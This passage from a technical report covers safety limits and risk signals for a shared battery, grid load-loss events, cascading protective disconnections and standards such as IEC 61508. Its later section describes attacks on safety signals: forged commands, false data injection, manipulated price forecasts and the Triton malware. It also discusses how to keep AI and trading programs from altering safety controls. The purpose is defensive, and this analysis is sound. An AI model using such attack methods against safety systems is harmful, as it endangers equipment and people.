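A tapering schedule would suit the battery well if it covered minutes instead of hours. At 50 °C, the safety controller could send limits of 500 kW for now, 400 kW in two minutes, 300 kW in four, and so on down to zero in ten. Each new message would replace the old schedule. If the messages stopped, the programs would still reduce their power fast enough for cells warming by 0.5 °C a minute. The scheduler could also charge the most urgent cars first, because it would have the limits for the next ten minutes.

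### What devices did when contact failed

Real equipment doesn't always follow these rules. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) describes laboratory tests by the network company Energy Queensland. When the internet connection failed, the solar power system had no stored schedule and instantly dropped to its minimum limit. When the inverter, which converts the panels' current for the grid, lost contact with the device that passed on its limits, it cut exports to zero instead of the 1.5 kW promised in the customer's contract. Both responses protected the local network from excess power.

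A test on customers' homes found the opposite problem. For 15 minutes one afternoon in August 2024, Energy Queensland lowered the export limits in three ways, including cancelling the current limits so that homes had to fall back on their fixed ones. Of the sampled homes, 43% of those in contact with the server exported too much, as did 76% of those that had never registered with it.

Bletchly doesn't separate the three tests, so it isn't clear how many homes failed to fall back. Many of the failures may have had little to do with messages, because 45% of the homes with a small fixed limit, which need no messages, also exceeded that limit at some point that day.

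SA Power Networks reports a far better result, with devices following their limits in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals. But this figure comes from the devices' own data and covers the whole trial, during which the company expected the limit to be at its 10 kW maximum 98% of the time. A home with a smaller solar system can't exceed that maximum. The Queensland test is harder and more useful because it deliberately lowered the limits and used separate smart meters.

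In New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, installers now have to test that each new system keeps its exports within 1.5 kW and then reduces them to zero within five minutes of an order. The communication link stays up during the test, so the test can't show what the system does when the link is lost. Laboratory certification now includes a separate test for lost communication, but it can't detect installation mistakes.

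### When to loosen a limit

A limit that depends on a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the safety controller sends only "curtail" and "restore", and the programs immediately switch to 300 kW or 1,000 kW in response. With the fans running, the cells warm by 0.5 °C a minute at 1,000 kW and cool by 0.2 °C a minute at 300 kW. If the controller checks once a minute and uses 50 °C as its only threshold, the programs alternate between one minute at 1,000 kW and two or three minutes at 300 kW.

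Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for tightening and loosening the limit. If the controller curtails power at 50 °C but restores it only at 48 °C, the programs get four minutes of full power, then ten at 300 kW. The average is about 500 kW with or without hysteresis, but the programs can plan better around longer periods. A numerical limit of 500 kW would avoid the switching altogether, because at that power the fans remove heat as fast as the cells produce it.

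Control-IQ reduces the continuous insulin dose when it predicts glucose below 112.5 mg/dl and increases it when it predicts glucose above 160 mg/dl. The gap between these thresholds, called a dead band, keeps it from alternating between cuts and increases. A dead band differs from hysteresis in that its thresholds are the same whether glucose is rising or falling.

Even a well-timed release can be too abrupt. Suppose the safety controller lowers the limit to 500 kW because a cooling pump has failed, and an engineer then repairs the pump. If the repair hasn't worked and the limit jumps back to 1,000 kW, the cells heat up quickly. Raising the limit by 20 kW a minute instead takes 25 minutes and lets the controller detect the fault while the power is still low. The delay costs the trading company about 6 euros. The safety controller should be free to lower the limit as fast as the programs can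 follow.

After a power cut, CSIP-AUS requires a device to delete its stored limits, apply the default and fetch new ones. This is stricter than the rule for a lost connection, probably because the network may have changed during the cut. The device must wait at least a minute after the power returns before it generates, and then increase its output gradually. SA Power Networks notes that the internet may return later than the electricity after a long power cut, so the default limit may apply while the network is recovering.

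Two limits may also overlap. Suppose a home has a 5 kW export limit from noon to four o'clock, and an emergency limit of zero from one to two. Under the older rule in CSIP-AUS, the home doesn't return to the 5 kW limit at two o'clock, but under the newer rule it does. BSGIP prefers the newer rule but allows manufacturers to use either during the transition, so neighbouring homes that receive identical messages may export different amounts that afternoon. For the battery, the end of one limit should never cancel another. If the failed pump requires a limit of 300 kW and the temperature requires one of 500 kW, repairing the pump should raise the limit only to 500 kW.

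### Who may lift a limit

The safety controller can lift a limit automatically if it can measure that the cause has gone, as it can with a temperature limit on the battery. South Australian homes leave the default as soon as a valid limit arrives, and Control-IQ resumes by itself when the glucose readings return.

A person should decide whether to lift the limit if the cause may still be there without showing up in the measurements. For instance, two thermometers that disagreed may agree again by chance, so an engineer should find the fault before lifting the limit. The trading program should never lift its own limit, because it has a financial reason to do so too early. It can request more power, but it needs the safety controller's approval.

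A remote release shouldn't switch off local protection. Under the rules for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, a remote limit takes priority over one stored in the inverter, but automatic disconnection takes priority over all remote control.

### When a processor drops the less important work

Computer engineers face the same problem of release in mixed-criticality systems, where important and less important programs share a processor. In the standard model, which Steve Vestal proposed in 2007, each critical task has more than one estimate of its running time, from realistic to very cautious.

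Suppose the battery's temperature estimate and the trading program share a processor that repeats its work every 100 milliseconds. The temperature estimate normally takes up to 30 milliseconds, but might take up to 80. The trading program takes 50. Normally both fit, with 20 milliseconds to spare. In the worst case they would need 130, so if the temperature estimate is still running after 30 milliseconds, the processor changes mode and drops the trading program.

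A simple rule is to restore the dropped program as soon as the processor has no unfinished work, which here would be at the end of the same cycle. But if a faulty sensor makes every temperature estimate slow, the processor will drop and restart the trading program ten times a second, and the program may never finish a plan. The processor could instead wait for 50 normal cycles (five seconds) before restoring the program. This is another use of hysteresis. As with the battery, a longer wait means fewer interruptions but more lost work.

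The mode change may also come just when the limit falls, because a rapidly warming battery may need more calculation and the processor may drop the trading program to make room for it. If the processor also drops the code that applies new limits, the program's last request for 600 kW could stay in force. Engineers should therefore treat the code that applies limits as critical, even though the code that maximises income is not. The program would then cut its power to the new limit at once and look for the most profitable plan later.

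## When many systems respond to the same signal

When a signal is only a measurement or a price, each receiver sets the size of its own response. If many receivers respond at once, the total correction may be far too large even if each individual correction is sensible.

### How sensible corrections add up

Suppose ten programs share the battery and together draw 100 kW more than the limit. The safety controller sends all of them the size of this overload. Once a minute, each program cuts its own power by a fraction *k* of the overload, or raises it by the same fraction of the gap if the total is below the limit. With *N* programs and an overload of *e*, the result after a minute is:

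next overload = (1 − *Nk*)*e*

If each program removes 5% of the overload, the overload halves every minute. If each removes 30%, together they cut 300 kW in response to a 100 kW overload, leaving the total 200 kW below the limit. Each program then adds 60 kW, which raises the total to 400 kW above the limit. On a real battery, the swings stop growing once the programs' power reaches zero or the full amount requested, and the total then alternates between those two levels.

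The overload dies out only if *Nk* is between 0 and 2. A program that removes 30% of the overload at each step works well alone, taking it from 100 to 70 and then 49 kW. Six such programs overshoot but still settle, while adding a seventh makes the swings grow. The maker of the seventh program could miss this problem even after testing it thoroughly on its own.

Delay makes this worse. If the programs respond to a reading that is one minute old, the formula becomes:

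next overload = current overload − *Nk* × overload one minute ago

The table gives the overload in kilowatts for ten programs. Negative numbers mean that the total is below the limit.

| Share each program removes | Age of the reading | Start | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Current | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 5% | One minute | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
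| 10% | Current | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | One minute | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 30% | Current | 100 | −200 | 400 | −800 | 1,600 |

Ten programs at 10% remove the overload in one minute if their readings are current. If the readings are old, the programs keep cutting after the overload is gone, and the total swings above and below the limit indefinitely. A one-minute delay lowers the bound on *Nk* from 2 to 1, and a two-minute delay lowers it to about 0.62.

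In other cases, each response adds to the overload. Then *k* is negative, and the overload grows at every step. If ten systems each add 5%, it grows by half each time. Weaker responses only slow this growth, so designers need to know whether a response reduces the overload or adds to it before they choose a remedy.

### Virginia's data centres

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then tried several times to reconnect it, as they should, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault didn't clear, and the area's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

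Data centres have batteries or flywheels to bridge such dips and diesel generators for longer outages. Many also count the dips, and NERC's *Incident Review*, from the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids, explains that three within a minute typically make such a site switch to its backup supply until a person switches it back. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first and immediately took about 1,260 MW of demand off the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

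Both mechanisms had worked as designed. Automatic reconnection usually restores a line sooner, and repeated dips can be a reason to expect an outage. But the switches produced the pattern that the counters were set to detect, and many sites had similar counters.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. A conductor on another Virginia line pulled free from its fitting, which had apparently overheated because its bolts were badly tightened. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. The line's protection again worked correctly, but 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power within half a minute. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which, according to PJM, caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of demand, to leave the grid about a minute after the first. PJM puts the total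 at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two groups. That was over a fifth of all demand in Dominion's area.

The second wave is more worrying because a site that leaves when the voltage is high raises it further, which may drive out the next site. Leaving when the voltage is low at least raises it, although here the dips ended by themselves almost at once.

This time the chain stopped after two waves. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, above the normal 60 Hz. Operators reduced generation, and PJM's balance of supply and demand was back within its permitted range in nine minutes. Operators and automatic switches also disconnected capacitor banks, which had been raising the voltage. The data centres returned within 30 minutes, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. But the loss was two and a half times as large as those of July 2024 and February 2025, and NERC has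 analysed several other sudden losses of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025.

A data centre's owner considers such a transfer a success if the computers keep running, so has little reason to change the settings. ESIG, an organisation of grid engineers, compares the problem to the 2003 North American blackout, when power stations' protection settings, each reasonable on its own, disconnected a great deal of generation from the grid at once.

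### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany found a similar weakness in its solar panels before it caused a blackout. European grids run at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use. An early rule therefore required small solar systems to disconnect immediately at 50.2 Hz. The rule was harmless while there were few of these systems.

By 2011, however, the same threshold applied to many gigawatts of panels. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If panels producing 10,000 MW had disconnected together on a sunny afternoon, a slight surplus would have become a severe shortage. Reducing output was the right response to a surplus, but the total reduction would have been far too large, as when ten programs each remove 30% of an overload.

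The newer German rule makes solar systems reduce their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 Hz, the same panels would reduce their output by only 4%, or 400 MW, and the reduction would grow if the frequency rose further. In 2012, the German government also ordered a retrofit of more than 300,000 existing systems. Some older inverters could not reduce their output gradually, so installers gave them different disconnection thresholds. A study for the grid operators estimated the cost of the retrofit at 65 to 175 million euros. Writing the gradual rule before the panels were installed would probably have cost much less.

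### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage in Spain was already high and unstable when power plants producing more than 2,000 MW disconnected within about 20 seconds. Several disconnected because their protection detected too high a voltage. Some of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without doing useful work. When they stopped, the voltage rose further for the plants still connected.

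The loss of generation also made the frequency fall. Automatic emergency systems disconnected customers to stop the fall, but voltage tends to rise when there is less demand on the lines, so the disconnections made the high voltage worse. Seconds later, the Iberian grid separated from France and collapsed.

The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to several interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and the disconnections themselves. Protective disconnection spread the failure, but the voltage problem came first. Spain's government also found that some plants appeared to have disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which this was allowed. Correct settings might have slowed the cascade and given operators more time, but they would not have fixed the voltage problem, because even a correctly set plant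 has to disconnect eventually if the voltage keeps rising.

### Risk limits that make markets riskier

Banks and investment funds often limit how much they might lose on a bad day. Suppose ten funds each hold 100 million euros of the same shares, and each fund's limit is a loss of 2 million euros if the price falls by twice its usual daily movement. When the usual movement is 1%, every fund is exactly at its limit.

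If the usual price movement rises to 1.25%, each fund may hold only 80 million euros of the shares, and together the funds have to sell 200 million. If these sales push that movement up to 1.6%, the permitted holding falls to 62.5 million and the funds have to sell again. The sales reduce each fund's own holding but increase the measured risk of the shares that all the funds still hold.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin describe this mechanism in their essay *Endogenous Risk* (2003). Traders who act on the same risk forecast change the market it describes, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. One of their examples is the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of automatically selling more as prices fell. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash these sales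 caused.

The spiral weakens if investors with different limits are willing to buy. Regulators can encourage such differences, or base the limits on a long average of price movements so that one bad week does not force everybody to sell. But a long average reacts slowly when the danger is real.

### Self-protection and obedience

These cases are strong evidence that shared reactions can be dangerous, but only indirect evidence about risk signals, because no safety controller sent a message in any of them. Data centres in Virginia and power plants in Spain used their own measurements to protect their own equipment. Germany's inverters also measured the frequency themselves, although their rule was meant to protect the grid. Funds calculate their own risk, often under limits that a regulator or manager sets.

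The overload formula is the same whether a program receives a message or reads its own thermometer. But a sender can help prevent an overload, because it may know how many receivers there are and can send each one a different limit, whereas nobody can give each data centre in a district a different voltage.

However, messages can make systems respond more simultaneously. A voltage dip is deeper in some places than in others, but a price that changes at midnight changes for every customer at the same second. To reduce this effect, British rules have since 2022 required new home car chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before responding to such a change. The owner can override the delay.

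### Smaller, staggered or assigned responses

A graded response prevents overcorrection by keeping *Nk* small. On the battery, ten programs that each remove 5% of the overload never overshoot if their readings are current, but after three minutes they still exceed the limit by 12.5 kW, which the cells may not tolerate. The safe fraction also depends on how many programs respond. If the owner connects 50 programs with the same setting, *Nk* is 2.5 and the swings grow. Therefore, either the safety controller should send the number of active programs along with the overload, or the designers have to choose *k* for the largest number that might connect.

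Chung and colleagues simulated graded responses on three test grids with one, two and four data centres. Their simplest controller changed a data centre's power in proportion to the worst voltage deviation, so the data centre drew less when the voltage was low and more when it was high. The second wave of data centres in Virginia did the opposite. On the smallest grid, the simplest controller and two more elaborate ones all reduced voltage violations substantially.

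The differences were larger on the bigger grids. The best controller there used a model of how each data centre's power affects the voltage at different points, which a simple proportional rule lacks. Controllers that reduced violations more also tended to process fewer AI requests.

Staggering lets each program respond strongly without adding to the others' responses. If ten programs take turns and each removes 30% of the remaining overload, less than 3 kW is left after the tenth turn. But at one minute per turn, this takes ten minutes, twice as long as uncooled cells at 50 °C can withstand full power.

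Programs that respond at random times don't need a fixed order. If each of the ten programs has a 10% probability of responding in any minute, one responds on average. None respond in about a third of minutes, while four or more respond in roughly one minute in 80, and the total then falls below the limit. Each program must also read the overload again just before it acts. If all ten calculate a 30 kW cut at the start and carry it out at random times, they still cut 300 kW in total.

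Assigning each program a share in advance avoids both the overshoot and the waiting. If ten programs each have to remove 10 kW of a 100 kW overload, the total reduction is correct from the first minute. The coordinator needs an agreed way to divide the limit and an up-to-date list of connected programs. If two programs stop responding, 20 kW of the overload remains, so the safety controller still has to measure the total and correct the shares.

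None of these three remedies is enough when a response worsens the condition that triggered it. If data centres disconnect because the voltage is high, each departure raises the voltage for the others. Spreading the departures over ten minutes gives operators time to act but doesn't prevent that rise, so it is better for the data centres to stay connected.

### Staying connected through short disturbances

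A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected during a disturbance of limited depth and length. On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve such a rule for data centres and other large computing sites. According to PJM (2026), the rule would cover sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would have a year to do so.

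*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes PJM's draft from September. While the voltage is close to normal, a site must keep drawing the same power. In a moderate dip, it may reduce its power in proportion to the fall in voltage, and in a deep dip, it may reduce its power as much as it needs to. Either way, it must return to more than 90% of its earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Cooling equipment may switch off if the voltage falls below 35% of normal.

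Egan and Choi also compare the rules of other American grid operators and utilities:

| Rule | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| PJM, September draft | Back above 90% within 2 seconds |
| ERCOT, Texas | Back above 90% within 2 seconds |
| MISO, central United States, draft | Back above 90% within 1 second |
| Dominion, Virginia | Stay connected through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each |
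| American Electric Power | Stay connected through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances |

Dominion's rule closely matches the six dips of 2024. The American Electric Power rule would be weaker in such an event, because a site whose counter reacts to the third dip could satisfy it and still disconnect from the grid. Utilities can also help by leaving more time between reconnection attempts, so that no minute contains three dips, but this keeps a line that could have returned to service off for longer. NERC advises utilities to take data centres into account when they set the reconnection sequence.

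A data centre with batteries should be able to ride through six such dips fairly easily, because the dips of 2024 lasted about a third of a second in total and the batteries can carry the load until a generator starts. However, a site that does not respond to the first dips has less warning if a real outage follows. Riding through dips is a bigger change for sites with flywheels, because many of these systems start a diesel engine at the first dip and then need a person to switch the site back to the grid.

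Exempting existing sites would avoid that expense but leave much of the danger. ERCOT's rule exempts many sites that were already running or had permission to start by 14 November 2025. PJM decided to include existing sites, which matters because it already supplies about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, more than twice the loss of July 2026. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of that event if the data centres had followed it. This is plausible, since the event began with a fault that the line's protection cleared normally, but the sites have not yet shown that they can comply.

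National rules will take longer. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file the first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The draft standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026: *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026: *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). According to Wharton's August slides, this first phase covers connection requirements and the data engineers need to model how sites trip and recover. It sets no minimum for ride-through, but NERC is expected to add one in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a NERC draft paper recommends the Texas rule as the starting point.

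How quickly a site should return to the grid depends on how long it has been disconnected. After a brief dip, generators are still running to supply the missing demand, and ESIG warns that demand which stays low can push up the frequency, overload lines and set off further outages. The draft rules therefore allow only a second or two for sites to return. After sites have spent hours on backup power, the grid has adjusted to the lower demand, and thousands of megawatts returning at once would be a new shock. NERC therefore recommends agreed rates for gradual reconnection, and PJM plans to develop its own in early 2027.

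## False and forged risk signals, and how the chain is protected and tested

The data centres in Virginia reacted to real voltage dips, but a risk signal can also be false. The battery's owner has to plan for four faults. The safety controller may miss a danger or give a false alarm. An attacker may forge an alarm, or suppress or alter a real one.

### A missed danger

Suppose the battery's thermometer has drifted and reads four degrees too low. When the cells reach 55 °C, it shows 51 °C, so the safety controller still allows 400 kW. The programs stay within this limit, but the cells still overheat.

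With a second thermometer, the controller can detect a disagreement, and with a third it can use the middle reading. It can also check a reading against basic physics. Cells that deliver 500 kW without cooling should warm by 0.5 °C a minute, so a reading that stays at exactly 46 °C for ten minutes is suspicious. In *Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (2026), frozen readings on a simulated test grid made the voltage look flatter and gave a false impression of stability.

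The number of thermometers that must agree affects both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each thermometer misses 1% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently of the others:

| Thermometers needed to lower the limit | Dangers missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Both of two | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Any two of three | 0.03 | 0.03 |

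In practice, sensors often fail together. Three thermometers at the cool end of a module would all miss a hot cell at the other end. The trip therefore needs its own sensor, preferably one that measures something other than temperature, such as the gas that damaged cells give off.

### A false alarm

If the thermometer reads five degrees too high, cells at 47 °C appear to be at 52 °C. The limit is then 300 kW instead of 800 kW, which costs the company 39 euros an hour.

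False alarms also affect the people who run the equipment. An engineer who has investigated fifty false warnings may well ignore the next one. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries warn that AI systems in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) may raise false alarms that stop production needlessly and distract operators, who may then make further mistakes. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

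One protection is to require two of three thermometers to agree. Another is a graded limit, so that a false reading reduces power somewhat instead of causing a full stop. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, also requires designers to specify how often each safety function may trip without cause.

### A forged alarm

A forged limit of zero would stop both programs, cost 96 euros an hour, and delay any ambulances that were charging. On a grid, many devices obeying false commands could cause a real emergency. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) simulated the worst that attackers could do by controlling part of the small-scale energy equipment on Oahu, Hawaii. Voltages first fell below the permitted range when the attackers controlled 40% of the equipment's capacity, although smaller shares could overload lines. An operator can therefore reduce the harm by ensuring that no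 single account can command most of the devices.

The usual protection against forgery is a digital signature, a code that the safety controller calculates from the message and a secret key. The other programs can check the signature but can't create one, so the trading program can't send the charging scheduler a false limit to get more power for itself. The signature should also cover the time stamp, so that nobody can pass off an old message as a new one.

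However, a signature proves only who holds the key. A dishonest employee, or an attacker with a stolen key, can send a false limit with a valid signature. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, tested a defence for such cases on two simulated networks with solar panels, voltage regulators and, on one of them, batteries. The check looks up the 25 earlier commands given to similar devices in the most similar conditions, such as voltage, time of day, electricity price and sunshine. It then calculates:

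score = | commanded value − median of the 25 earlier values |

Both values are fractions of the largest value previously sent to the device. If a command limits a solar plant to 0.2 at noon, when operators would normally allow 1, the score is 0.8. The check rejects the command if its score exceeds a threshold.

Blakely compared this context check with a simpler familiarity check, which tests whether the sender usually controls the device and whether the value is within its usual range.

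| Simulated commands | Refused by familiarity check (%) | Refused by context check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an insider | 0 | 91.7 |
| Switching off all devices in an area | 0 | 64.4 |
| Cutting solar output when the price is positive | 0 | 3.9 |
| Opening circuit breakers | 94.2 | 0.1 |
| Genuine commands | 16.3 | 1.3 |

The context check didn't cover circuit breakers, so the two checks work best together. Their combined rate of wrongly refused commands was 16.8%, however. The result for solar cuts was poor mainly because most of the cuts were small. When Blakely replayed recorded moments with the full range of cuts that operators normally use, the context check refused about half of the cuts. On the larger network, about a quarter of the hostile commands to solar panels and regulators went to devices with no voltage measurement nearby, and the check let all of these through. Blakely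 also assumed that attackers couldn't change the measurements.

The context check has another weakness when used on a safety signal, because a real emergency may not resemble anything in the records. If a cell fails on a cool morning, the check might reject a limit that the battery urgently needs. The check therefore suits commands that raise a limit better than commands that lower one.

### A suppressed or altered alarm

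If an attacker blocks the message, the expiry times and default limits that protect against accidental loss also apply. If the attacker changes 500 kW to 900 kW in transit, the signature no longer matches and the programs reject the message. A false measurement is harder to detect, because the safety controller uses it to calculate a wrong limit and then signs that limit correctly. According to *Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, false data can hide real voltage violations while changing the overall size of the deviations only modestly. A monitor that tracks only this overall size could miss the attack. Comparing the readings with those from a sensor on a separate connection is a better test.

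Attackers can also manipulate prices or the forecasts behind them. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They altered the data that a German price-forecasting model used, such as expected wind power, and planned production with the false forecasts. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible production.

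The direction of the error mattered as well as its size. A forecast that is 20 euros too high in every hour leaves the cheapest hours unchanged, but one that makes expensive hours look cheap leads the factory to run in those hours. The factories' operating limits stayed in force, so false prices could cost money but could not make a plan break those limits. Nothing similar protects a plan from a false safety limit, which is another reason to send limits separately from prices.

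### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software, later named Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the plant's everyday controls and were meant to shut down the process in dangerous conditions. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute, alleging that the software was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

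The attack caused no explosion or leak. The controllers have redundant processors that check each other, and when their programs no longer matched, the controllers shut the plant down. This happened twice, and investigators discovered the attackers only after the second shutdown. A shutdown without an obvious cause therefore deserves a security investigation as well as a search for a broken part.

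The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the programming position. Separate safety hardware gave less protection than it should have because attackers could reach it over a network and change it. On the battery, an attacker who controlled the safety controller could send "1,000 kW" with a valid signature, whatever the temperature.

### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

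Refusing every doubtful alarm is unsafe, because real danger can damage the equipment that reports it. A fire may melt a thermometer cable before the controller has a second reading. Suppose an unverified message asks for 500 kW for ten minutes, and obeying it costs 5 euros. If ignoring a true message leads to a 3-million-euro fire in one case out of 100, ignoring a true message costs 30,000 euros on average. The programs should therefore obey if more than one in 6,000 such messages is true.

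Obeying every alarm is unsafe too, because an attacker who sent a message every ten minutes could keep the battery at half power indefinitely. The owner could use asymmetric rules to deal with both problems:

- **To lower the limit**, one plausible warning is enough. If it is unverified, it applies for ten minutes, and a person investigates if it is repeated.
- **To raise the limit**, the programs need a valid signature, a recent time stamp and two thermometers that agree. The limit then rises gradually.

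IEC 61511 has a similar asymmetry, since a safety system that has put a process into a safe state normally has to keep it there until somebody performs a reset. Blakely's system rejects a command if the context check returns no result, which is sensible when the command raises a limit but dangerous when it lowers one.

These rules work only if the tighter setting is safer, but cutting plasma heating, cooling pumps or a whole region's demand can increase the danger. Designers should set a minimum setting for essential equipment and limit how much power one unverified message can cut from a region.

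### No write access, and a trip that needs no signal

The trading program has to read its limit, but it never needs to change the safety controller's temperature threshold, clock or code, so the safety controller should reject any command from it to do so. The program can request more power from the coordinator that divides the limit. The coordinator should have no access to the threshold either.

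The agencies' guidance recommends a similar separation for AI systems. It says plants should send data out to these systems without giving them permanent access to the control network, and should use one-way transfers to business networks. A data diode enforces one-way transfer in hardware, for example with a light transmitter at one end of a cable and only a receiver at the other. Even without write access, a program may be able to change what the safety controller measures.

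The breaker must also work when the safety controller sends nothing or sends a false limit. It needs its own thermometer and logic, and should open if either loses power. Suppose the risk signal fails to prevent overheating in 1 of 100 dangerous events, and the breaker fails in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 100,000 events. But if the safety controller and the breaker share a thermometer that fails in 1 of 1,000 events, both fail about 100 times as often.

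In their voluntary guidance, the agencies say that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable or produce false information. For the battery, an LLM agent could plan sales within a limit, but conventional software should calculate that limit. The agencies don't object to all AI in control equipment, and their examples include small predictive models that help a local controller stay in a known safe state. But they want plants to be able to return to non-AI control, and they say that humans are ultimately responsible for safety.

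### What the standards require

The general standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they work. For a function that rarely has to act, such as the battery's breaker, level 2 means that its chance of failing when needed is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Level 3 means a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

The standard also requires designers to assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average, unless it meets the safety requirements. An ordinary controller must also be independent of the safety system. If one device performs both safety and ordinary functions, all its hardware and software count as safety-related unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent.

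IEC 61511 requires similar separation in the process industry. An ordinary control system may write only to selected variables in the safety system, and a broken connection must not stop the safety system from making the process safe. Since 2016, the standard has also required a security risk assessment.

Under IEC 61511, designers may credit a protective function in an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose the battery would overheat once a year without protection, and the owner accepts once in 5,000 years. Without any credit for the programs' self-restriction, the breaker has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires level 3. With the full tenfold credit, it has to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of 500, which requires level 2. A risk signal may therefore allow designers to build the trip to a lower level.

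A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Designers will have to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but the detailed security requirements remain in other standards, such as IEC 62443. Gofore (2025) reports that the new edition also includes the "black channel" approach, which treats the network as unreliable, so the sender and receiver add their own checks for lost, delayed or damaged messages. These checks are designed to detect accidental errors, so the battery's messages would still need signatures.

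The rules for AI depend on how well engineers can verify it. Class I is AI they can assess with existing safety standards, class II is AI that needs additional methods, and class III is AI for which no adequate methods are known. A draft described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I, but covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software.

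That specification is still in preparation. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes AI inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The battery's breaker belongs to the last group. BSI says existing standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI harder for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of the specification will turn the report's subjects into requirements. The third part will give examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of it on 11 April 2026.

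### Finding unsafe combinations

Several controllers can cause an accident together even if none of them is broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for such cases. Analysts first list the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the information each receives. They then ask how each command could become unsafe:

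| Problem | Example for the battery |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The safety controller does not lower the limit at 50 °C |
| A command causes danger | The safety controller cuts the power to the cooling pumps |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The scheduler adds cars before the trading program has reduced its power |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The safety controller lifts a limit before an engineer has repaired the pump |

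The last step is to work out why each problem might occur. Suppose a separate program switches off the fans to save electricity when the cells are cool. The safety controller also detects that the cells are cool, so it raises the limit to 1,000 kW. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the battery to run at full power without cooling. The analysts could then require the fans to be running before the limit rises.

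In Virginia, the switches that reconnected the line and the data centres' dip counters interacted in a similar way, so an analysis of both might have revealed the danger. But STPA can find only interactions between controllers that the analysts include, and it doesn't estimate how likely an accident is.

### Contracts between controllers

A contract states what a controller guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Suppose the battery has no cooling, and full power warms it by one degree a minute. Its contracts could be:

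- The programs guarantee to stay within the limit, assuming that it never falls by more than 100 kW a minute.
- The safety controller guarantees that the limit never falls faster than this, assuming that the programs stay within it.

Each guarantee depends on the other, but engineers can avoid circular reasoning by checking them one minute at a time. If the programs are within the limit at 14:00, they draw at most 1,000 kW and the cells warm by at most one degree in the next minute. The limit therefore falls by at most 100 kW, and the programs can reduce their draw fast enough to stay within it at 14:01. The same reasoning applies to each minute after that.

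The contracts also show when the argument fails. If a damaged cell warms the battery by three degrees a minute, the limit falls by 300 kW a minute. The programs then no longer guarantee anything, and the breaker has to protect the battery.

### A verified controller for a robot
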